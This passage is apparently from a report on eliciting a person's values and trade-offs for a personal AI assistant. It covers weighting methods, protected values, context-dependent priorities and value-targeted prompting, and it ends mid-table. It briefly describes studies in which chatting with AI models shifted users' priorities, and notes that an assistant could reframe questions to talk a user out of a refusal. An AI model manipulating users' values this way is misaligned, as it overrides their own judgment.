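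Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested the effect of matching on language models instead of people in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models 50 invented personalities and had them complete a personality test twice, once honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression. The test presented the same 60 statements either separately for rating or in 30 pairs closely matched for desirability. Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts towards a better impression. All 45 were statistically significant with ratings, but only 4 were with matched pairs.

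The matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, though they also yielded half as many answers. The result supports the logic of matching, but it is weak evidence of how much people would fake, because language models may respond to such instructions differently from people.

Matching is probably harder for values than for personality traits. A portrait of someone who wants power over others will rarely sound as admirable as one of someone who cares for her family. A writer could soften it to "she likes to take responsibility for a team", but the new wording may measure something other than power. Caring and self-direction are easier to match, since most people admire both. Ana also has less reason to fake her answers for a private assistant than for a job application.

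### When an assistant needs to compare people

To advise Ana on freelancing, the assistant needs to know how much she values self-direction relative to security, but not her overall level. Positively worded blocks are therefore adequate, and simple scoring will usually rank her values in nearly the same order as the Thurstonian model would. The model still helps if some statements are much more appealing than others, but a developer has to fit it to many people's answers first. Merk and colleagues found that samples under 500 were too small for their questionnaire.

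An assistant can easily misread scores from the Thurstonian model, because they compare a person with other people. If Ana scores 0 on caring and 1 on tradition, she values caring about as much as the average person and tradition much more than average. She may still put caring first, because most people rate it far above tradition. To find out which she puts first, the assistant should use the model to predict how often she would choose caring statements over tradition statements. This prediction includes the thresholds, which reflect how appealing the statements are to people in general.

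Overall level matters when the assistant applies one standard to several people, such as a fixed threshold for asking permission. Ben's choices between positively worded statements reveal little about whether he values security strongly enough to exceed that threshold.

It also matters when one assistant acts for several people. Suppose Ana and Ben share a household budget and disagree about how much to save. Both may rank security second among their values, but their rankings don't show who would be more troubled by having no savings.

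When the assistant borrows information from similar users, the kind of similarity that matters depends on what it is predicting. Someone with the same gaps between values as Ana may make similar choices when those values conflict, even if one of them cares less about all of the values. But that person's answers might not predict well how often Ana wants the assistant to check with her before it acts.

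For these uses, the assistant could keep Ana's and Ben's direct ratings alongside their choices. The choices would show the gaps between each person's own values more reliably. The ratings would give some indication of how strongly each person holds those values overall, though rating habits would still affect them. Before deciding how much the household should save, the assistant should ask them both what having no savings would mean for them.

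## Measuring what a person would give up

Ana now has two job offers. Job A pays more, so it is more secure, and job B gives her more freedom. An assistant that used her direct ratings as weights (0.90 for self-direction and 0.85 for security) would favour job B by 0.51 to 0.49. It would favour job B whether job A paid £200 or £20,000 more, because ratings, like rankings, don't include the amounts at stake.

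Morton (2017) says in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that the question of whether saving money is more important than saving lives is ill-formed. People can answer it, but the answer has no definite meaning until someone says how much money and how many lives. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states the general requirement that a weight must be proportional to the value of a one-unit change on its scale.

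### The additive value model

Decision analysts usually combine several values in an additive model, like the one for the supervisor's inbox. For Ana's jobs it is

total value of a job = (weight of security × security score) + (weight of freedom × freedom score)

Each score runs from 0 for the worst level among the offers to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1. The scores reflect how much Ana values each improvement, not just its size. If the salaries on offer run from £30,000 to £50,000, the assistant can ask her which salary feels halfway between them in value. If she says £37,000, that salary scores 0.5, because the first £7,000 matters as much to her as the next £13,000.

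The model works only if Ana's preferences meet certain conditions. She must be able to compare any two jobs, and her preferences must not form a circle. The value of extra pay must also not depend on how much freedom a job offers, a condition known as preferential independence. For two values, Morton gives an exact version called the Reidemeister condition, under which three even exchanges imply a fourth. In this example, Ana gives up pay for more days a week on which she sets her own hours:

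| Pay cut | Days with her own hours | Ana's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 to £50,000 | From none to one | Even exchange |
| £40,000 to £35,000 | From none to one | Even exchange |
| £60,000 to £50,000 | From two to four | Even exchange |
| £40,000 to £35,000 | From two to four | Must also be an even exchange |

The first two rows imply that Ana loses the same amount of value from either pay cut, and the first and third imply that she gains the same amount from either increase in freedom. But she might reject the fourth exchange. On £35,000 she might need a second job in the evenings, and four flexible days would then be little use to her. In that case no pair of weights would represent her preferences correctly.

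Sometimes the solution is to combine two overlapping criteria into one. Morton's example is a house buyer who values a nearby park less if there is also a swimming pool. She wants somewhere to exercise, so the model should score opportunities for exercise instead. In other cases the model has to multiply the values. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality, because perfect health is worth nothing if it lasts no time.

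### Swing weighting

Swing weighting measures what it is worth to Ana to move from the worst level of a value to the best level on offer. The assistant would proceed as follows:

1. It lists the worst and best levels of security and freedom among the offers.
2. It asks Ana to imagine a job with the worst level of both.
3. It asks which of the two she would raise to its best level first, and gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points.
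4. It asks how much the other swing is worth to her compared with the first. If it is worth half as much, it gets 50 points.
5. It divides each number of points by the total to get the weights.

Here are Ana's answers for two versions of the offers:

| | A pays £20,000 more, B lets her choose her desk | A pays £200 more, B lets her set her hours |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the security swing | 100 | 10 |
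| Points for the freedom swing | 20 | 100 |
| Total value of job A | 100/120 = 0.83 | 10/110 = 0.09 |
| Total value of job B | 20/120 = 0.17 | 100/110 = 0.91 |

Her general priorities are the same in both columns, but the recommendation is different. Each job's total equals one of the weights because each job is best on one value and worst on the other.

With more options, the value with the largest weight doesn't always decide the outcome. In an example from Morton, a buyer compares five houses. The buyer gives the most weight to the swing in price from £220,000 to £120,000, followed by location, size and character. The cheapest house gets the lowest total because it scores zero on everything except price. The house with the highest total gets only half the possible points for price but does well on the other three criteria.

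Trade-off weighting produces the same kind of weight by asking a different question. In the first version of the offers, the assistant would lower the extra pay in job A until Ana found both jobs equally good. If that happened at £4,000, choosing her desk would be worth a fifth of the £20,000 swing, assuming every pound counts the same. That matches the 20 points she gave it.

In the second version, £200 gets 10 points and setting her hours gets 100, so by the same calculation setting her hours is worth £2,000, half as much as choosing a desk. Ana is unlikely to believe that. Extra pounds may matter less as pay rises, but probably not enough to explain the gap. More likely, she gave too many points to the small swings, the desk and the £200. Correcting this would only increase the winner's lead, so both recommendations stand.

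### People adjust their weights too little

If a difference in pay shrinks to a tenth and every pound counts the same, the points for it should also shrink to a tenth. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people make this adjustment. Their range sensitivity index compares the change people make with the change they should make:

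index = (new odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

The odds are the weight divided by one minus the weight. The index is 0 if people leave the weight as it was and 1 if they adjust it fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that Von Nitzsch and Weber's values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, so on average people made about a third of the full adjustment to the odds. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when they asked directly for ratios.

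*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of measuring attribute weights in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights.

To see what these numbers would mean for Ana, suppose she gives a £20,000 swing 100 points and setting her own hours 50. Security then has a weight of 0.67, and job A wins. If the pay gap falls to £2,000, the swing should drop to 10 points and job B should win easily. The table shows what would happen if she adjusted as much as Fischer's participants did:

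| Method | Index | New weight of security | Recommended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.64 | A |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.47 | B |
| Trade-off weighting | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.37 | B |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.17 | B |

Only direct rating leads to the wrong job, but swing weighting makes the decision look close when it isn't. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to an attribute's range than direct-ratio weights did. The analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise judgments, was significantly less sensitive than those two methods too, so it was no substitute for them.

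Fischer's explanation is that people adjust their weights to the range when the task makes them compare amounts of one thing with amounts of another. Trade-off questions do this most directly, but they were biased towards the most important attribute, giving it more weight than the other two methods did. An assistant could ask Ana both kinds of question and look more closely if her answers favour different jobs.

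People may also have a reason to keep their weights steady. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found that weights changed little with the range, and suggested that people judge importance over a range of plausible options they already have in mind. Someone who says pay matters twice as much as location may be thinking of all the jobs she could realistically get, in which case she has no reason to change her answer when comparing two particular offers.

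Monat proposes to use such fixed importance weights but to score each option on an equally broad scale. Suppose Ana says that salaries she would consider run from £25,000 to £75,000, and that freedom runs from 0 for no control over her work to 1 for full control. An extra £20,000 then covers 0.40 of the pay scale, and £200 covers 0.004. If choosing her desk adds 0.02 to her freedom and setting her hours adds 0.50, her original ratings give sensible answers:

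| | Gain from job A | Gain from job B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 against the desk | 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| £200 against her hours | 0.85 × 0.004 = 0.0034 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 |

An assistant could ask for the weights and ranges once and reuse them. But the same numbers imply that Ana would give up about £26,500 a year to set her own hours, and nothing she has said supports that figure, because she rated security and self-direction as guiding principles without seeing these ranges. The approach may therefore be good enough when the stakes are very unequal, but for closer decisions the assistant needs to ask her about the trade directly.

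Monat compared the two approaches with 42 graduate students and staff, who evaluated three cars at almost the same price. With swing weights, 14% of them scored a car above one that cost $100 more but had slightly better fuel economy and style, while nobody did so with importance weights and broad scales. Two thirds preferred giving importance weights. Monat counted the preference for the cheaper car as an error, although a buyer might reasonably want to save $100. He also designed the test around a heavily weighted attribute that barely differed between the options, which is where swing weighting is most likely to fail. The broad scales also varied widely, with the price people considered very poor for a family car ranging from $22,000 to $60,000.

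### Inferring weights from whole choices

In a conjoint task, Ana repeatedly chooses between complete options, such as jobs with different combinations of pay, hours and job security. She doesn't have to state any weights, because a statistical model estimates the ones that best explain her choices.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, asked people to choose from 14 sets of three imaginary homes, described by six attributes with five possible levels each. The model has to estimate how attractive each person finds each of the 30 levels from only 14 choices, so it starts from the pattern across the whole sample and adjusts it to fit the individual. Each person's estimates therefore depend partly on other people's choices.

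The weight of an attribute is the difference in attractiveness between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all attributes. Suppose Ana's choices imply that moving from the lowest to the highest pay adds 3 units of attractiveness, and moving from the least to the most freedom adds 2. Pay then has a weight of 60%. If the developer had left out the highest salaries, so that pay could add only 1 unit, its weight would be 33%. Conjoint weights depend on the range of levels, just as swing weights do, so an assistant must recalculate them for offers with a different range.

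Policy capturing uses judgments instead of choices. A doctor might read descriptions of many patients and say how likely she would be to prescribe a drug to each. A regression then estimates how much each symptom or test result affects her answers. Classic studies often asked for more than 100 judgments, and Cash and Oppenheimer suspect that participants got tired and used simpler rules than they normally would.

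Researchers have long compared these inferred weights with the ones people state. In *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early studies and found that people consistently overestimated how much they relied on minor pieces of information and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Ana might say that pay, hours, colleagues and location all influenced her, even though her choices depended almost entirely on pay.

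People may know their own weights better than they can state them. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), many people could pick out their own set of weights from among other people's. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* gave a similar task to 32 British family doctors. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those researchers had inferred from their decisions. One would expect them to recognise the stated policies more easily if stating weights gave them special access to their own thinking.

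A gap between stated and inferred weights doesn't prove that the stated ones are wrong, because either set can contain errors. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of this gap compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistical methods and one by asking the person. The same applies to comparisons of stated priorities with ratings of AI responses.

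Cash and Oppenheimer's results suggest considerable error on the statistical side. In their first study, 239 people chose between homes in two sessions a day or two apart. After each session, they divided 100% among the homes' attributes according to how much each had influenced their choices. Random guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly.

| | Inferred weights | Stated weights |
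|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted in the same session | 93% | 82–83% |
| Choices predicted in the other session | 83–84% | 81–82% |
| Average correlation between sessions | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The inferred weights did much better only on the choices used to estimate them. On other choices, their advantage was about 2 percentage points. They were also less stable, partly because people chose inconsistently.

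Stated and inferred weights correlated 0.53 to 0.54 on average in this study. In a second study, 825 people chose between jobs, homes, colleges or romantic partners, and the average correlations were 0.48 to 0.51. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, the correlations were still only 0.59 to 0.65, so much of the gap between the observed correlations and a perfect one comes from the method rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Ana's ratings would probably match her choices less well than the participants' did, because the participants were describing decisions they had just made, with the possible levels fresh in their minds.

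Choices on paper aren't a perfect standard either. In a third study, people chose one of three songs from descriptions of features such as tempo and decade, then listened to all three and rated them. Among those with a single favourite, only 40% had chosen that song, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Job descriptions may be more informative than a list of a song's features, but Ana could still choose a job for its flexible hours and find that she hardly uses them.

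### Values that people refuse to trade

Suppose a third offer, job C, pays £50,000 more than job B but requires Ana to hide safety faults from customers. The assistant asks how much extra pay would make up for that, and she says no amount would. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values like this one, which people say they won't trade for anything else, especially money.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging such a value for money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two protected values, such as one life and another, a tragic trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital money. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the child, but they thought better of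 him for taking his time when he had to choose between two children. Some people may therefore refuse a trade-off question because even considering it seems wrong.

If Ana refuses to name a price, she may hold a protected value, but she may also find the question confusing or think that £50,000 isn't enough. The assistant could ask whether hiding a fault would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable however great they were. It could also ask whether hiding ten faults is worse than hiding one. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tend to treat the amount of harm as less relevant, because they object to the act itself. A conjoint task is less useful here because, if Ana rejects every job that involves hiding faults, her choices won't show whether she would always do so or just wants more pay than any of the jobs offered.

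A weight can't express an absolute refusal. Suppose hiding a fault takes away *h* units of value for Ana and each extra pound of pay adds *p* units. However large *h* is, she would accept once the extra pay exceeded *h*/*p* pounds. The mathematical conditions for an additive model normally include the Archimedean axiom, which rules out any value that no amount of another can outweigh.

A very large weight would reproduce her refusal for any realistic salary, but it would distort other decisions. If hiding a fault counts as much as losing £1 million, and the assistant weighs risks in proportion to their probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to hide a fault counts as much as losing £1,000. The assistant would then advise Ana to turn down a £900 pay rise that carried this risk, which she may consider absurd. With an infinite weight, even the slightest risk would outweigh everything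 else she cares about. A rule that excludes certain options fits her answer better, though it can't decide between options that all break it.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people with values they said they would never trade away to think of cases in which the benefits might justify an exception. Many then accepted that exceptions existed. People were also more willing to make trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely. This suggests that people sometimes say "never" because they haven't thought of the cases in which they would make an exception. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers don't show that these people would make exceptions in real life.

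Tetlock's work suggests that people may also accept a trade they first rejected if they come to see it as a choice between two protected values instead of a sale. For example, they may see money for a hospital as a way to treat other patients. Describing the offer differently could reveal what someone really thinks, but an assistant could also use it to talk Ana out of a refusal.

The assistant should therefore change the facts, not only the description. It could ask Ana whether she would keep quiet about a scratch on the casing, or delay announcing a serious fault for a day if an immediate announcement would put someone in danger. If she accepts both, it can record that she won't hide dangerous faults for money. If she still refuses, it should record the refusal rather than a very large number.

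## Measuring how priorities change with the situation

All the choices that the assistant has put to Ana so far were about work. Now she has a medical question. Her doctor offers her a well-tested treatment with weekly hospital visits and a newer one that she could manage herself at home. Ana's general ratings, 0.90 for self-direction and 0.85 for security, slightly favour the treatment at home. But she puts security first when her health is at stake. Suppose she would have given these ratings if the assistant had asked about each area separately:

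| | Self-direction | Security | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Health | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

Her general ratings equal the averages, so they don't describe her career or her health priorities well. The gap of 0.05 is much too small for her career and is in the wrong direction for her health.

The general gap also depends on what she is thinking about. If a share *w* of her thoughts is about her career and the rest about her health, the gap is 0.25*w* − 0.15(1 − *w*). With equal shares, it is +0.05. If she has just come from the doctor and *w* is only a quarter, it is −0.05, and security comes first in her general profile although her priorities within each area have not changed.

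### Relevance, reordering and noise

Ana's answers can differ between occasions even though her ranking of values stays the same, because different values are relevant each time. For example, tradition is relevant to a wedding but not to tax software.

They can also differ because she reorders her values. Security and self-direction are both at stake in her career and in her treatment, but she ranks them differently in each. The difference may also be noise, because someone who is tired, misreads a question or has no firm preference will sometimes answer the same question differently.

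An assistant should treat these cases differently. If only relevance has changed, it can keep one ranking and apply the values that matter to the request. If Ana reorders her values, it needs a separate ranking for each area. If the difference is noise, it should ask more questions and average the answers. This is how the three would show in her answers to a set of short scenarios:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
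|---|---|
| Ana says that a health scenario doesn't affect her independence at all | Relevance |
| Both values are at stake, and she favours security in most health scenarios and self-direction in most career scenarios | Reordering |
| Her answer changes when the assistant repeats the same scenario | Noise |
| Her answers differ between health scenarios, but each stays the same when repeated | Details of the scenarios that matter to her |

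Because of the last pattern, one scenario per area isn't enough. If the only health scenario is about surgery, Ana's answer could mean either that she puts security first in medical matters or that she is just afraid of operations.

Differences in stakes can also look like reordered priorities. Medical decisions often put more at risk than career decisions, so Ana might choose security more often in medical scenarios even if her trade-off weights were the same in both areas. The scenarios should therefore involve similar gains and losses in both areas, and the assistant can check this by asking her how large each gain or loss seems.

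### Splitting the variation

Researchers can divide the gap between two values into parts:

gap = overall average + person + situation + (person × situation) + error

The person part is how much more someone favours self-direction than other people do, whatever the situation. The situation part is how much everyone's gap changes in a particular situation, such as a medical one. The person × situation interaction is the change in an individual's gap minus the change that everyone shows.

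Take Ana and Ben, who have the same general gap of +0.05. Suppose Ben's gap is +0.05 in both areas and that the answers contain no error:

| | Ana, career | Ana, health | Ben, career | Ben, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situation | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Person × situation | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
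| Gap | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Ana and Ben differ only in the interaction, so a general questionnaire would give them the same gap even though they need different advice about their health. If each person gave only one answer in each area, the assistant couldn't distinguish the interaction from error, and Ana's −0.10 might be a slip.

Repeating scenarios shows how large the measurement error is, but new scenarios usually add more information. Suppose error changes Ana's gap by a standard deviation of 0.07 each time, and her true gap varies between scenarios in the same area by a standard deviation of 0.15. If the assistant asks about four career scenarios and four health scenarios, twice each, it can estimate the difference between her average gaps in the two areas with a standard error of 0.11. Using the same 16 questions for eight different scenarios in each area lowers the standard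 error to 0.08. Either design would detect a difference of 0.40. A sensible compromise is to repeat a few scenarios, to estimate the error, and use new ones for the rest.

The assistant should still use the general profile after a single health question. Suppose people's gaps in health matters vary around their general gaps with a standard deviation of 0.20. If Ana's first answer implies a gap of −0.15, the best estimate of her health gap is −0.07, about 59% of the way from her general gap to that answer. If her answers to four different health scenarios average −0.15, the best estimate is −0.12, 85% of the way.

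### How often people change the same answer

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured noise in moral choices by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order.

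Three of these pairs were uncontroversial, and people departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. In the three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who departs from her usual choice at random 13% of the time will give different answers about 23% of the time when asked the same question twice. Answers are therefore noisiest in close comparisons, such as Ana's between self-direction and security, where an assistant most needs them to be reliable.

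*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less a person's models agreed. Independent errors alone would not produce this pattern, which suggests that some people had begun to decide differently.

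Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them or got bored, and their choices alone can't show which. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. An assistant could ask a user who has changed her answer whether she has changed her mind. Both studies were only about kidneys, so they don't show how people's priorities differ between areas of life.

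### Choosing actions in everyday dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced VALACT-15K, a dataset that covers a broader set of situations. It uses 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, two language models wrote actions to express each of Schwartz's ten earlier values, and every question offers four actions that express different values. In one question, a mother learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. Her options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to go over their agreement.

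Huang and colleagues recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each filled in the 40-item PVQ and then answered 120 scenario questions, including five attention checks and five repeats. The correlation between the PVQ profile and the scenario profile was 0.41, which the researchers describe as a gap between knowing and acting.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The correlation appears to compare the group's average scores on ten values, not each person's two profiles, so it doesn't show how well Ana's questionnaire answers would match her own choices. With only ten data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.30 to 0.83.

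People may also choose an action for reasons unrelated to the value it was meant to express. Proposing a meeting may be the best advice for the mother, whatever the respondent's priorities. The average choices of the human participants and of ten language models correlated at 0.99, which could mean that some actions were clearly more sensible than others. Test developers could reduce this problem by offering actions that raters consider equally sensible, just as they match statements in forced-choice questionnaires.

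When a scenario was repeated with its options reordered, people chose the same action 69.4% of the time. Random answers would match 25% of the time, so consistency was about 59% of the way from chance to perfect. The repeats came within one session, so memory may have raised the match rate, and five repeats are too few to measure how noisy any one person's answers are.

The scenario method also needs many questions. Each value appears in four out of ten questions, or about 43 of the 107 that every participant had to answer. Huang and colleagues chose this number to estimate how often a person picks each value to within 15 percentage points. That leaves only about nine appearances per value in each of the five areas of life, so even a questionnaire that takes around two hours is too short to show how one person reorders ten values across them. For Ana's treatment, the assistant needs to compare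 only two values in one or two areas, which is feasible.

### Asking about each setting

Asking people how important each value is to them in a particular part of life takes less time. *One and Not the Same* (Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo, 2012) did this with adolescents from six groups in Israel and Germany, who rated values separately for their family, their school and their country. Because the same people answered for every setting, this kind of design can show whether a person's values change order between settings. *Value differentiation in adolescence* (Daniel et al., 2012), a related study of 3,497 adolescents, uses the term "value differentiation" for how much the importance of a person's values depends on the setting. Measuring this also requires repeated questions, because noise alone makes ratings differ between settings.

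In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) gave 112 people from seven countries a description of an AI assistant working in healthcare, education, collaborative writing or the public sector. Participants rated how far the assistant should align with each of 56 values, or marked the value "Irrelevant". Ratings differed between settings, but a different group of 28 people rated each one, so the study can't show whether the same person would rank values differently in another setting.

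An "Irrelevant" option could help an assistant separate relevance from importance, if the question is clear. Many participants marked values such as wealth, health and enjoying life as irrelevant because AI isn't human. They were judging whether the values apply to a machine, so we can learn little from their answers about whether health matters in a hospital. The assistant should ask Ana whether the choice of treatment would affect her independence, and only then how much that matters to her.

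### Inferring values from conversations

*Value Faces* infers a separate profile for each of a person's relationships from old chats, rather than asking the person. The software splits each chat into pieces wherever nobody writes for two hours. A language model then rates how strongly the person expresses each of ten values in each piece, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5, or reports no evidence. Pieces that reveal more about values count for more in the profile.

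The developers tested it on 79 chat histories from 18 people, most of them young. They built the profiles from 70% of the pieces and tested whether the software could use the values in each remaining piece to match it to the right relationship. It chose correctly 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% expected from guessing. Before seeing their results, participants also said whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship than in another. When neutral answers were excluded, they agreed with the software about which relationship showed more of the value in 71.2% of cases. The developers asked only about the largest differences for each person, so agreement on smaller ones would probably be lower.

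These results show that people express different values to different people, but not that they rank their values differently. Ana may write about achievement to her manager and about caring to her sister because the conversations are about different things. The "no evidence" option prevents the software from treating silence about a value as opposition to it, but it doesn't make the topics comparable. To test whether Ana's ranking changes, the assistant would need conversations with both her manager and her sister in which the same two values conflict. One participant whose profile showed little self-direction in a friendship explained that he was more supportive with that friend, which could reflect either a change of role or a change of priorities.

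### Values from moment to moment

Diary studies record what matters to people as they go about their day. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, what matters to a person in general, from value states, what matters to them during a particular activity. For example, someone who values security highly may go all week without thinking about danger, then think of little else while driving on ice.

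In Skimina and colleagues' diary study, an app prompted 374 people in Poland seven times a day for a week. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them at the time, using items such as "avoid danger" and "enjoy yourself". Participants reported 13,873 activities and said that other people or circumstances had imposed about 31% of them. An assistant that infers Ana's values from her calendar could therefore mistake an obligation for a priority. The researchers analysed only the voluntary activities, and found that different values were linked to different kinds of everyday behaviour.

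Their other study shows how a value can go undetected when none of the observed behaviour is relevant to it. They compared 703 people's general values with how often they did 209 everyday things, and found clear patterns for only four of the 19 values. Achievement had no clear pattern, but the list contained nothing about success at work or in education. An assistant that sees only Ana's leisure plans might wrongly conclude that achievement doesn't matter to her.

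A person's average can be stable even when their states change a lot from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that, for the Big Five personality traits, stable differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary behaviour and feelings. The rest comes from the situation, individual reactions to it and error. If value states vary similarly, one rating would be a poor guide to Ana's usual priorities. Each person in the Polish study reported about 25 voluntary activities. The average of 25 ratings would have a reliability of 0.85 to 0.92 if Ana's deviations from her average are independent.

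### Priorities just after talking with an AI

A conversation with an assistant can itself change value states. In the experiment from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's priorities moved towards personal interests after they discussed someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, but the prompt named no values and told the models to help people think without recommending anything.

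The conversations moved priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with reading a fixed text. Most of this shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw scores changed little, so people didn't report caring much less about others.

After the next task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences were between −0.07 and +0.10 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. The shift may have faded with time, or the new dilemma may have brought other values to mind. The people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on their task than those who read the text, so extra time to think might account for part of the shift.

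The effects of trying to change people's values or moral judgments can last longer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. It also cites a 30-minute exercise that had detectable effects on people's values after four weeks.

If an assistant built Ana's general profile from answers she gave just after such a conversation, it might record its own influence as her values and then base its next advice on them. It could ask her before the conversation instead. Answers given straight afterwards are more useful for predicting what she will choose at that moment, because the values active during a decision predict it best. But Ana will live with a treatment or a job for a long time, so the assistant should ask her again the next day, before she commits.

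### Stable values and constructed preferences

Repeated measurement assumes that Ana has priorities before anyone asks about them. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasts two views. In the first, people already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, and a careful researcher only has to obtain it. In the second, people have settled answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values as they respond, so the wording of the question can influence the result.

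Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence for the second view. In a well-known series of experiments, people compared a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the gamble with the likelier prize but asked a higher price to sell the other. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. Most of these reversals go in the same direction, so repeating the questions and averaging the answers wouldn't remove them.

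However, research cited in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that a person's overall order of values usually changes slowly, over years. The students who took Merk and colleagues' values questionnaire twice, months apart, also gave similar answers both times. Such similar answers would be unlikely if people made up their priorities each time they were asked.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the evidence for stability comes mostly from broad questions in an unchanged format, while the strongest evidence that people construct their priorities as they answer comes from questions about specific amounts and from changes in format. A repeated questionnaire may also influence answers in the same way each time, so stable answers don't prove that another format would give the same result. In the Dutch study of job values, for example, the position of good pay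 depended on whether people ranked or rated the values.

Ana may have cared about safety and independence for years without knowing how much medical risk she would accept to avoid hospital visits. Suppose treatment at home adds 3 percentage points to her risk of complications. She chooses it when the assistant describes both the home and hospital treatments, but when asked for the largest extra risk she would accept, she says 1 percentage point. Averaging the two answers would give a number she has never endorsed. The assistant should show her the contradiction and let her decide, with her doctor's advice, which answer she stands by.

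## Turning a value profile into AI behaviour

The assistant now has to turn Ana's ratings, her portrait scores and the record of her choices into advice. The simplest way is to put her whole profile into the language model's instructions, but a profile can cover 19 values, and most requests involve only a few. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore built a system that picks out the values relevant to a request and mentions only those.

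### Picking values for each request

To test the system on varied users, the researchers selected 152 of the 959 Americans who had completed the PVQ. They chose people whose profiles differed as much as possible, with eight for each of the 19 possible top values. Language models wrote and checked 1,501 requests for advice, each setting two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other. In one, someone could take a six-month, fully funded residency to produce a series about street vendors, but would have to leave three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins, who all rely on this person's help.

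The system handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model marks each value's relevance to the request as 0 (not relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central).
2. The system multiplies each mark by the user's centred score for that value.
3. It takes the two values with the highest products as targets.
4. It tells the model to give advice consistent with the targets, and to put them ahead of up to two relevant values that the user scores below her own average.

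If every value gets a 0, as in a purely factual request, the system ignores the profile.

### Full profiles and targeted ones

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used most of the scenarios to develop their methods and kept 132 for the final test. They compared targeted instructions with no information about the user, with demographics (age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity), and with the full profile, which sorted all 19 values into five bands of priority. They also trained a small add-on to the model for each value, using pairs of replies that did and didn't express it. Another language model then rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The table shows the average rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, counting only the values relevant to the request:

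| What the system used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
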